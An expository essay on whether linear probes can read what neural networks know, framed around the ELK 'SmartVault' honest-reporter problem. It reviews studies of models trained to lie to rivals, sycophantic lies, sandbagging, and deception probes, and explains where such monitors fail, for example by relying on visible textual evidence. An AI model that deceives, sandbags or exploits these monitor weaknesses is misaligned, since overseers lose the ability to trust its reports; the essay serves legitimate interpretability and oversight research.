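Some facts concern two vectors at once. In grammar, for example, every word in a sentence except one depends on another word, and the syntactic distance between two words is the number of links between them. In "The dog chased cats", the words "dog" and "cats" depend on "chased", and "The" depends on "dog", so "The" and "cats" are three links apart. A network could store these distances by giving each link its own direction and describing each word by its path from "chased":

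- chased: (0, 0, 0)
- dog: (1, 0, 0)
- cats: (0, 1, 0)
- The: (1, 0, 1)

The difference between "The" and "cats" is (1, −1, 1), and its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the right distance. This works for every pair, because the links that two paths share cancel out.

Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to look for distances of this kind. The probe multiplies the difference between two words' activations by a trained matrix B and takes the length of the result (*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, 2020). Training fits the square of this length to the distance between the words in the tree (*Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, 2024). According to Lee and colleagues, the restriction to a linear map was meant to stop the probe from learning to parse sentences by itself.

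The distance is a quadratic function of the activations, because squaring a length multiplies them together. Researchers still often call this a linear probe because B is a linear map. No weighted sum of the two words' activations can replace the distance, for the same reason that none could check the multiplications. The pairs dog–dog and cats–cats contain the same vectors as dog–cats and cats–dog, so a weighted sum would give both sets the same total, but the distances add up to 0 for the first set and 4 for the second.

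Even this quadratic form may not capture everything. White, Pimentel and colleagues (*A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, 2021) replaced it with a more flexible one based on the radial basis function, a measure of similarity that decreases with distance. The new probe had the same number of parameters and did significantly better in all six languages they tested. They conclude that networks encode at least part of their syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. The equal number of parameters makes the comparison fairer, but the new probe may still do better because it computes more of the syntax itself. A better fit also doesn't show that the network uses syntactic distance.

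The same problem arises when a model has to track which attribute belongs to which person. Suppose it reads "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome" and tags Alice and Paris with +1 and Bob and Rome with −1. A name and a city belong together when their tags are equal. A linear probe can read any one of these tags, but it can't compute whether two of them are equal. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list this kind of binding among the variables that researchers expect to find with linear maps. A linear map could find the tags in this example, but matching a name to its city would still require comparing their tags.

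A transformer can make that comparison in one step. An attention head computes how strongly one token attends to another by multiplying entries of one token's vector with entries of the other's and adding up the products. A linear probe can do as much as a single neuron, but an attention head can read relations between two vectors that a linear probe cannot. This weakens the argument that a linear probe can do as much as the network's next step.

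### Crowded layers

Linear probes can fail even if the linear representation hypothesis is true. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zⱼ is the value of feature j and aⱼ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that for each feature i there is a probe vector bᵢ for which bᵢ·h is close to zᵢ.

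The onion code shows that information can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. The 0.76 in the example is the sum of one contribution from each position, so the simplified code satisfies linear representation in this sense. Csordás and colleagues call the code nonlinear because different positions share the same directions. Under either description, the information is not linearly accessible to the probe.

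Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, causes a milder version of the problem. Applying the probe vector to the sum above gives

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. If bᵢ·aᵢ is 1, the first term is the value the probe should report. The rest is interference, which each active feature adds to in proportion to its overlap with the probe vector.

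Feature directions can overlap a great deal, as long as each probe vector is orthogonal to the other features' directions. If "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (1, 1), the probe vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" read both perfectly. With more features than dimensions, the probe vectors can't all be orthogonal to every other feature's direction, so the question is how small the overlaps between probe vectors and other features can be.

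Suppose at most k of the m features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1. If every overlap is below ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, and Garg and colleagues show that about k² log m dimensions are enough to keep all overlaps small. They also prove that no arrangement can do much better. With too few dimensions, some probe vector must overlap noticeably with at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift the reading in the same direction, so an input that activates them produces a wrong answer. Nearly the same limit applies to yes/no features with a threshold.

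A nonlinear readout needs far fewer dimensions than a linear one, according to older results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering signals from few measurements. The last column of the table is for a million features with ten active.

| Readout | Dimensions, without constants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, enough | k log(m/k) | 115 |
| Linear, at least | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 |
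| Linear, enough | k² log m | 1,400 |

With the constants from Garg and colleagues' proof included, a guarantee that every yes/no feature in this example is readable requires more than 22,000 dimensions, about four times as many as a layer of Llama-2-13B has.

But this guarantee covers the worst possible combination of active features, and ordinary inputs are much easier. If ten features with random directions are active in 5,120 dimensions, the other nine typically shift a reading by only about 0.04 in total, far too little to cross a threshold halfway between 0 and 1. With 140 active, the typical shift is 0.17, and a probe would give a false positive on about one input in 700. Its accuracy would still be high, but if 140 of a million features are active at a time, the average feature occurs in only one input in 7,000, so false positives would outnumber real detections by about ten to one.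 Crowding is therefore a greater danger than high accuracy suggests for rare facts, which are the ones the vault's owner cares about.

### Is the nonlinear readout reading or inferring?

The nonlinear readout in the first row of the table searches all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations and picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This list is exactly right when few features are active and the directions are suitable. The search requires knowing all million directions, and it assumes that most features are absent.

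The search still differs in an important way from the probe that weighs clues about tampering. If a layer stores skipped timestamps, a covered lens and a silent alarm, the search would return those three features without inferring tampering from them. It only unpacks them, as a program decompresses a file, so "reading" seems the better word for it.

It is less certain that the network has the same access. Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum and applies an activation function, and Garg and colleagues prove that readouts of this form face the same limit as linear probes. If only a search can recover a feature, no single neuron in the next layer can respond to it reliably. This is a good reason to expect networks to keep features linearly readable when they are about to use them, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, since attention heads multiply vectors and several layers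 together can do what one neuron can't. The small recurrent networks recovered their symbols over several steps.

### Do language models store facts nonlinearly?

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that nonlinearly stores a causal variable, meaning one that affects the output when researchers change it. They knew about the circles but classed them as linear features with several dimensions. Engels and colleagues accept that description because each circle lies in a flat subspace that a linear map can find. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, count the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. The disagreement is about what "linear" should mean, not about what the models do.

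The claim seems to hold so far, provided that "linear" includes flat subspaces of several dimensions, and the 2026 survey by Lee and colleagues doesn't clearly overturn it. Most of the survey's counterexamples to the strong version are circles, spirals or the small recurrent networks. The most likely exception is a feature for the word "an" in GPT2-Large. The survey lists it under "centroid affinity representation", separately from the linear and curved representations, but this listing doesn't establish that the model uses the feature.

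The evidence would be more reassuring if researchers had looked harder for facts that linear probes miss. Csordás and colleagues point out that the field is converging on methods that can find only linear solutions. They first looked for a subspace for each symbol, then for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and thought of the onion code only after inspecting the gates that control what the network stores. They kept looking because the network repeated the sequences correctly, so the information had to be somewhere. When a linear probe finds no sign that a language model represents some hidden fact, researchers usually have no correct output to show them that the probe has failed.

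Nonlinear structure can also make almost no difference to a linear probe. *DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) tested whether linear boundaries could separate 17 parts of speech in the activations of five language models. Its method merges examples with the same label into groups that don't overlap with other labels, so linear boundaries are enough if it produces 17 groups, one per part of speech. It produced 17 groups for four of the models and 1,487 for the fifth, RoBERTa-large. A linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of the training examples for RoBERTa-large.

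A more practical worry is that linear readouts may work best for common facts. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues of the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. It tested whether a single linear map could turn the activations for a subject, such as a country, into those for a related object, such as its capital. This tended to work when the two often appeared together in the training text, as countries and their capitals do, and to fail when they rarely did, as with companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had also found that linear maps worked better for capitals than for chief executives, even though the models had learned both relations well.

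The failure of a linear map doesn't show that the model stores rare pairs nonlinearly. The survey lists them as "representation not found", and the model may look up the chief executive in a later layer or use a different map for each company. The link with frequency is only a correlation, but it suggests that a method that works on capitals may not work on obscure facts. The easiest examples to label are often common ones, so a linear probe's record on them may overstate how well it would detect an unusual kind of tampering.

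## Does the linear restriction favour the honest reporter?

Even if some linear probe can read a fact, training still has to find that probe. In the SmartVault, the direct translator and the human simulator agree on every case that people can judge correctly, so the labels don't favour the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. The hope is that simplicity will favour it. A human simulator has to work out from the footage what a person would believe, which seems to take far more computation than reading off what the predictor has already computed. If so, limiting what the reporter can compute should leave only the direct translator.

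### Penalties on size and time

Christiano and colleagues examined this hope by considering training penalties for complicated or slow reporters. They modelled the predictor and the person as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. To answer even one question, the human simulator needs a copy of the person's whole net, including the relationships between its variables, whereas the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's net. A penalty on complexity should therefore favour the translator.

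Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The size of the human simulator depends only on the person's net, but the translator's rules can grow with the predictor. Suppose the predictor works with low-level physics and the question is how many people are in the room. Each layer between people and physics (rigid bodies, then molecules, atoms and fields) makes the translator's rule longer, until it may be longer than a full description of how a person reasons.

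A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to run the person's inference from the start for every question, while the translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. But with 10¹³ variables in the predictor, the translator might have to read a great many of them to answer one question. The simulator's computation time stays the same as long as the training questions require only easy inferences. Harder questions would increase it, but the two reporters might both fail on the hardest ones, such as what an encrypted message says, so those wouldn't help to separate them. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left more hope than the others, because some clever dataset might still make the honest reporter the faster one.

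They also considered penalizing a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. The human simulator depends on the predicted footage, which comes last. But the predictor can sometimes determine what a person will believe before it determines what is true. Suppose a careful robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it isn't yet clear whether the robber will take it. A reporter rewarded for answering early could then answer "safe".

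A linear probe is an extreme case of limiting a reporter's size and computation time, so it can't work through a long chain of human reasoning. But a penalty only discourages complicated reporters, whereas the linear restriction rules them out. If honest translation requires more than a weighted sum, the direct translator is ruled out too, and training will select whichever linear probe fits the labels best.

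### What the honest reporter has to compute

If the predictor represents what occupies each position in space, as in Christiano and colleagues' example, a linear probe can act as the direct translator. This requires a feature for each position that equals 1 when the diamond is there and 0 otherwise. The probe gives a weight of 1 to the features for positions inside the vault and 0 to the rest. Because the diamond can be in only one place, the probe outputs 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't.

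The sum also works when the predictor is uncertain, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. If the predictor gives a 50% chance that the diamond is on its pedestal, 20% that it is on the vault's floor and 30% that it is in a robber's bag outside, the probe returns exactly 70%.

Other questions about the vault are harder for a linear probe. Suppose the owner asks whether anybody is inside, and the predictor tracks two possible intruders who act independently. If each has a 50% chance of being there, the chance of at least one intruder is 75%, but the probabilities add up to 100%. If one has a 90% chance and the other none, the chance and the sum are both 90%. The sum therefore ranks the two cases in the wrong order.

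How the predictor stores the diamond's position also matters. Suppose it stores a single number, the distance in metres along a corridor, and the vault runs from 2 to 5. The diamond is outside at 1, inside at 3 and outside at 6. A linear score either rises or falls steadily with distance, so no threshold can separate 3 from both 1 and 6. The honest reporter would have to compare the distance with both ends of the vault.

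Christiano and colleagues also mention a translator that decides whether there is a diamond in the room by checking if the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If both variables are binary, this test is the negation of XOR, so a linear probe can perform it only if the predictor happens to store their XOR.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which produced the SmartVault report, offered prizes for ways to elicit latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. Some would have made the reporter depend on a small, fixed set of activations for each question. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. Where it stores a claim may depend on the order in which it detects things, or on unimportant details. A linear probe can read every activation, but its weights are fixed too, so it has much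 the same problem.

Suppose the list has two entries, one about the diamond and one about the door, in either order. Each entry is "yes" if its object is secure. Four of the eight possible lists are enough to defeat a linear probe.

| Position of the diamond's entry | First entry | Second entry | Is the diamond secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second | No | Yes | Yes |
| First | No | Yes | No |
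| Second | Yes | No | No |

In each of the first three columns, the top two rows contain the same pair of values as the bottom two, so any linear score has the same total for both pairs of rows. The score therefore can't be above zero for the top two and below zero for the bottom two. If all eight lists are equally common, a linear probe can get at most seven right.

An honest reporter has to find the entry about the diamond before it can read it. The Alignment Research Center concluded that cases like this seem to force designers to let the reporter choose where to look. But a reporter with that freedom may look only at what it needs to work out what a person will believe. These are worst cases. The linear restriction depends on the predictor copying a claim to a predictable place before using it, and a transformer may well do that.

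### Reading a simulation that is already there

A linear probe can't simulate a person's reasoning, but it can read the result of a simulation that the predictor has already carried out. Language models are trained to predict what people write, and such simulations can help them do it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a model would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. If a layer stores such a belief along a direction, a linear probe can read it as easily as it can read the truth.

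Suppose a layer stores the truth and what a person would believe along separate directions. The two agree in the training cases, so logistic regression uses both, as it does with an incidental XOR feature. When something fools the person, the two directions push the score opposite ways, and the probe repeats the person's mistake if the layer stores the belief more strongly. Any such mistakes in the training labels would shift more weight towards the belief.

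The simulated believer could be almost identical to the model rather than an ordinary person. In a forum post about their study, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a very capable model might represent an agent like this that is wrong about one key point. A probe that read this agent's beliefs would be right on nearly every test question.

Some human judgments are simple enough for a linear probe to imitate. Sam Marks won an ELK prize with a proposal about a robber who blocks the camera by raising a screen that shows the diamond in place. Viewers notice the screen unless it goes up between two frames. As the robber gets faster, the direct translator's answer hardly changes, but the human simulator's answer flips once the screen goes up too quickly to see. Marks proposed penalizing reporters for such jumps. A linear probe's score has no jumps, but its yes/no answer changes when the score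 crosses the threshold. If the predictor represents how long the screen takes to go up, a threshold on that number gives exactly the viewers' verdict.

The linear restriction removes reporters that would have to simulate a person's reasoning from scratch, unless that reasoning is very simple, but it leaves those that read a simulation the predictor has already made. The data and what the network stores most strongly determine which of the remaining probes training finds.

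### Whose opinion does the probe read?

Labels can carry human mistakes into a probe, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the truth without any. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the activations for both. From each version it subtracts the average activations of all the versions with the same answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". It then fits a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

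(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term penalizes indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five language models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. The penalty doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. So a linear probe could still find the right answers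 when the model's own answers became less reliable.

People's beliefs, like truth, are often consistent under negation. Someone who thinks the diamond is in the vault also thinks the statement "the diamond is not in the vault" is false. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth are consistent in this way, but Christiano and colleagues had already expected that a dishonest reporter might pass consistency checks of this kind.

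Farquhar and colleagues proved that the penalty also allows many features other than beliefs. For any yes/no feature of the questions, if h is 1 where the feature is present and 0 where it is absent, a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a penalty of exactly zero. They also proved that anyone can convert an existing CCS probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers and has the same penalty.

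These theorems don't guarantee that the probes are linear. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana" and the other half with "shed". To sort them by this word without penalty, a probe must answer yes to the positive version of the "banana" questions and the negative version of the "shed" questions, and no to the rest. This is an equality test on the word and the version, so a linear probe can do it only if the network already stores their combination.

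Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, then applied CCS and two other unsupervised methods to Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. All three methods' accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. Many of the linear probes trained with CCS, which differed only in their random starting points, identified the added word 100% of the time.

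Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random words with a person's opinion. In the prompt, they introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and chose at random whether she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that these probes may only have checked whether two words in the prompt matched.

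The next experiment is closer to reading a simulation, because the prompt didn't state Alice's answer. It gave examples in which she classified texts by topic, correctly except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right answers.

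The evidence has limits, since the researchers found only inconsistent and inaccurate probes when they looked for ones that read the mistaken beliefs of people with particular political views. Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so a linear probe could still read the right answers even where CCS found something else. Both methods used linear probes, and their results differed because of the labels.

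### Training data that fit two probes

Correct labels don't ensure that a probe reads the right answer if another feature matches them perfectly. Mallen and colleagues' "quirky" models are useful for testing this. When such a model answers truthfully, its output matches the right answer, so a probe trained on truthful contexts could learn to read either. When "Bob" appears in the prompt, the model makes systematic errors, and the probe's readings on those errors show which of the two it learned.

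Across 12 datasets, linear probes usually gave the right answer regardless of the model's output, especially in the middle layers. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the AUROC were 0.9 in truthful contexts and 0.3 in untruthful ones, recovering 89% of the gap would give 0.83. On questions harder than those in the probe's training data, the method recovered 75%.

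This is the most encouraging evidence for honest linear readouts, because the probes could have learned a dishonest readout and mostly didn't. But Mallen and colleagues used only linear probes, so we can't tell from their results whether the restriction helped. Bob's errors are also a quirk added by fine-tuning, whereas a language model learns about ordinary human beliefs from most of its training text and may represent them more strongly.

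Linear probes can also favour the answer the model should give over the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, learned through rewards to tell allies the truth and to lie to rivals every time. Jayabahu then trained linear probes for the bit on conversations with allies, where the bit and the answer the model should give are identical. On conversations with rivals, these probes had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer, so they ranked the two bit values almost exactly backwards. Linear probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

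The second set of probes shows that a low score like 0.006 doesn't mean the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Those probes had about twice as many training examples, which may have contributed to the difference. Among the models Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, every one whose ally-trained probes failed this way had an earlier layer where those probes were perfect. This agrees with Mallen and colleagues' results for middle layers.

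Ordinary held-out testing can't reveal the problem. Jayabahu compared two linear probes on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that were both 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The prompt contains the secret bit, so an accurate probe may only be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu also tested a version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model prompted to deceive rivals, linear probes trained on both kinds of conversation were at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The late rise suggests that the probes read the result of a computation. But training them requires labelled conversations in which the model lies. The vault's owner would need labelled examples of tampering that fools people, and nobody can label those.

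### Truth probes on unfamiliar data

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared truth directly with what a user expects. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of true and false statements, including facts, logic and fiction. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but the probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

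In another test, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted the true ones as lies. A probe for truth should have an AUROC near 0 on these labels, and a probe for what the user expects should be near 1. The existing probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. However, a linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, including this one. A single weighted sum could therefore indicate whether a statement met the user's expectations, even when the user expected a false one.

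Other studies found less transfer between kinds of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that linear probes trained on one task generally failed on others, and that most pairs of probes pointed in quite different directions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that many probes confidently labelled statements as true or false when they were neither, and concluded that the probes had found proxies that only partly reflect truth. Poor transfer means that training on one kind of statement may not find a shared direction, but Ying and colleagues' joint probe shows that one could still exist.

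*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compared linear and nonlinear truth probes on statements phrased in ways less and less familiar to the model. Both got worse at almost the same rate, with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 respectively, so in this test the restriction made very little difference on new data.

The choice of training data matters much more. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used to train a deception probe explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. A single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing in hindsight the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108.

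Probes may also rely on evidence that any reader of the text could see. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. The activations often came from text that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions in the system prompt or reasoning that described it. When the researchers filtered out those tokens, the AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to behave badly without ever mentioning it. For these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89.

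For sandbagging, the probe was thus almost useless without the textual evidence. Such a probe resembles a human simulator in the respect that matters most to the vault's owner, since it works only when there is evidence a person could have found. *The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger effect for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the removal of highly predictive words, which means they now usually scored harmless requests as more malicious than malicious ones.

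A deception probe can do well even without access to the deceiver's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed records of AI agents running on Google's Gemini to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash. A linear probe on GLM's activations detected falsification by the Gemini agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with false alarms on 1%. Since the probe never saw Gemini's activations, it could detect only what another model could work out from the record, and it would miss deception that left no trace there.

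## What goes wrong if the readout may be any function?

Linear probes miss some of what networks store, but if the probe may be any function, a network counts as containing every fact that anyone could work out from its input. Adding a causal test doesn't help, because with an unrestricted map, a network counts as running every algorithm that solves its task.

### Counting information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

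I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the fact, R is the activations, H(T) is the uncertainty about the fact before anyone sees the activations, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty left for an ideal reader who has seen them. A yes/no fact with even odds starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the ideal reader is always 90% sure of the answer, and right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits remain, so the activations hold 0.53 bits of information about the fact.

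*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proposed that probing should estimate this quantity. Nobody can calculate the ideal reader's uncertainty directly, but no probe can do better than the ideal reader, so every probe gives an upper limit on that uncertainty. A probe that is 90% sure, and right that often, shows that the activations hold at least 0.53 bits. A stronger probe that is 99% sure, and right that often, shows that they hold at least 0.92 bits. The best probe gives the closest estimate, so on this view researchers should always use the strongest one they can train. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the answer in the activations.

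The data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing can't add information, is a problem for this view. A network computes its activations from its input, so they can't hold more information about a fact than the input does. And if no two sentences produce the same activations, a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its activations. Under this condition, which Pimentel and colleagues consider mild, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

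Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations at every layer, if we ignore rounding. An untrained transformer therefore holds as much information about grammar as a trained one. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network.

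Their experiments used deep MLP probes on 11 languages to compare BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Uncertainty about English parts of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so most of the information was already in the individual words. For grammatical relations between words, BERT's advantage was at most about 12% of the initial uncertainty.

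In six of the 11 languages, fastText seemed to hold more information about parts of speech than BERT. In theory, BERT's vector must hold at least as much, because it determines the word and the word determines its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues explain that a probe can't learn to convert BERT's vectors into fastText's well from limited data. Even their strongest probes therefore partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

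### An encrypted message

Suppose a robber sends an accomplice the plan in an encrypted message, and the SmartVault's camera films the encrypted text on the robber's phone. The robber has used a well-known cipher with a 128-bit key, and the message is long enough that only one key turns it into sensible text. The encrypted text then determines the message, because someone could try all 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. This would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion keys per second, but mutual information doesn't depend on computing time, so by this measure the encrypted text contains the whole plan.

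If the predictor's activations carry the characters on the phone's screen, they contain the plan too. An unrestricted reporter could break the code and reveal the plan, but it would be odd to say that the predictor had known it. Christiano and colleagues look for improved forecasts as one sign of knowledge, and the plan did nothing to improve the predictor's forecasts. A second predictor that had learned the key and decrypted the message could foresee the theft, unlike the first. Mutual information can't distinguish between the two, because both hold exactly the same amount of information about the plan.

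Defenders of weak probes can reply that they use them to measure how close the information is to a usable form, as Alain and Bengio intended, not to measure information in this sense. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable case for simple probes. But they point out that "easy to extract" needs a proper definition, and that the number of layers in a probe doesn't provide one, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it is wide enough.

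The encrypted message is a good argument for some limit on the probe's computation, but the limit could be very generous. Neither a linear probe nor any MLP probe that researchers could realistically train can break the cipher.

### Swapping activations

One possible fix is to accept any readout as long as the network uses the information the readout finds. The robber's plan would fail this test, because the first predictor's forecasts don't depend on it. A popular way to test for use is the interchange intervention, a form of the activation patching that Kudo and colleagues used on arithmetic puzzles. It compares the network with a specific algorithm the network might be running.

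*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition. The hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by adding the ones digits, carrying a 1 if necessary, and then adding the tens digits. The test uses two sums, 27 + 64 and 18 + 11.

1. Work through both sums with the algorithm. The first has a carry and the second doesn't.
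2. Work out the first sum again, but with the second sum's carry. The answer is now 81 instead of 91.
3. Run the model on both sums and record the activations at one layer.
4. Use a reversible map to convert both sets of activations into new coordinates, one of which is supposed to hold the carry.
5. Copy that coordinate from the second sum to the first, convert the result back into activations, and let the model continue from there.
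6. Check whether the model answers 81.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains the map to maximize this accuracy.

In a toy model with two activations, the map could convert them into their sum and their difference. Suppose the sum is 4 when there is a carry and 0 when there is none. If 27 + 64 produces (3, 1), the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. If 18 + 11 produces (−1, 1), the sum is 0. Replacing the first input's sum with that 0 and keeping its difference of 2 gives a pair that converts back to the activations (1, −1).

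This map is linear. Researchers usually allow only rotations, a kind of linear map, for much the same reasons that they prefer linear probes.

### Any algorithm fits

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map may be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it, with an accuracy of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with texts.
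- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Because the activations identify the input, the map in the proof can add 27 and 64 itself and write the carry into the chosen coordinate. After the swap, the coordinates describe "27 + 64 without a carry", a combination that no real input produces. The map can convert this combination into any unused activations, including ones that make the network answer 81, such as a vector extremely close to the one for 40 + 41. The network may never carry anything, since it only has to answer 81 when it receives suitable activations.

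Geiger and colleagues point out that Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) had already raised this kind of problem in philosophy. They argued that naive accounts of what it takes to run a program are trivial, because almost any physical system would qualify. A common response was to require that the system also have the right causal structure. The new theorem shows that even this requirement is trivial if the mapping is unrestricted. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions is not enough to know where the network represents each variable.

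### Matching networks that can't do the task

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different strengths, including nonlinear ones built from reversible neural networks.

One task was hierarchical equality. Given two pairs of items, the network must answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The researchers trained small networks to do this almost perfectly, then tested whether the networks first compare the items within each pair and then compare the two results. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the two comparisons. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where they were stored. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights,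 which had learned nothing about equality.

Training didn't always find an accurate map. For an algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed around 50% with every type of map. Further tests suggested that the nonlinear maps were too small for this algorithm.

In another experiment, the researchers trained one network to use the formula "(A and B) or (B and C)" and another to use the equivalent "B and (A or C)", so they knew the right algorithm for each. Linear maps matched each network perfectly with its own formula from the second layer, but reached only about 75% and 65% with the other one. Nonlinear maps matched both networks almost equally well with either formula, which hid the difference. The linear restriction therefore helped to identify the right algorithm.

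One experiment used Pythia language models and a task called indirect object identification, which is to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is giving, then names the other. With nonlinear maps, this algorithm could be matched with 100% accuracy to randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be matched to them after training, though less accurately than before. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

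The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own performance. Training seems to put the relevant information into a form that simpler maps can use. Sutter and colleagues felt that this favoured the linear representation hypothesis, but they couldn't justify that formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

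### Does the restriction have to be linear?

The encrypted message and the theorem rule out unlimited readouts, but neither singles out linear ones. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proposes choosing among the alternatives by requiring that a family of probes stay the same when the activations are stretched, rotated or shifted. Linear probes meet this condition, but so do quadratic ones.

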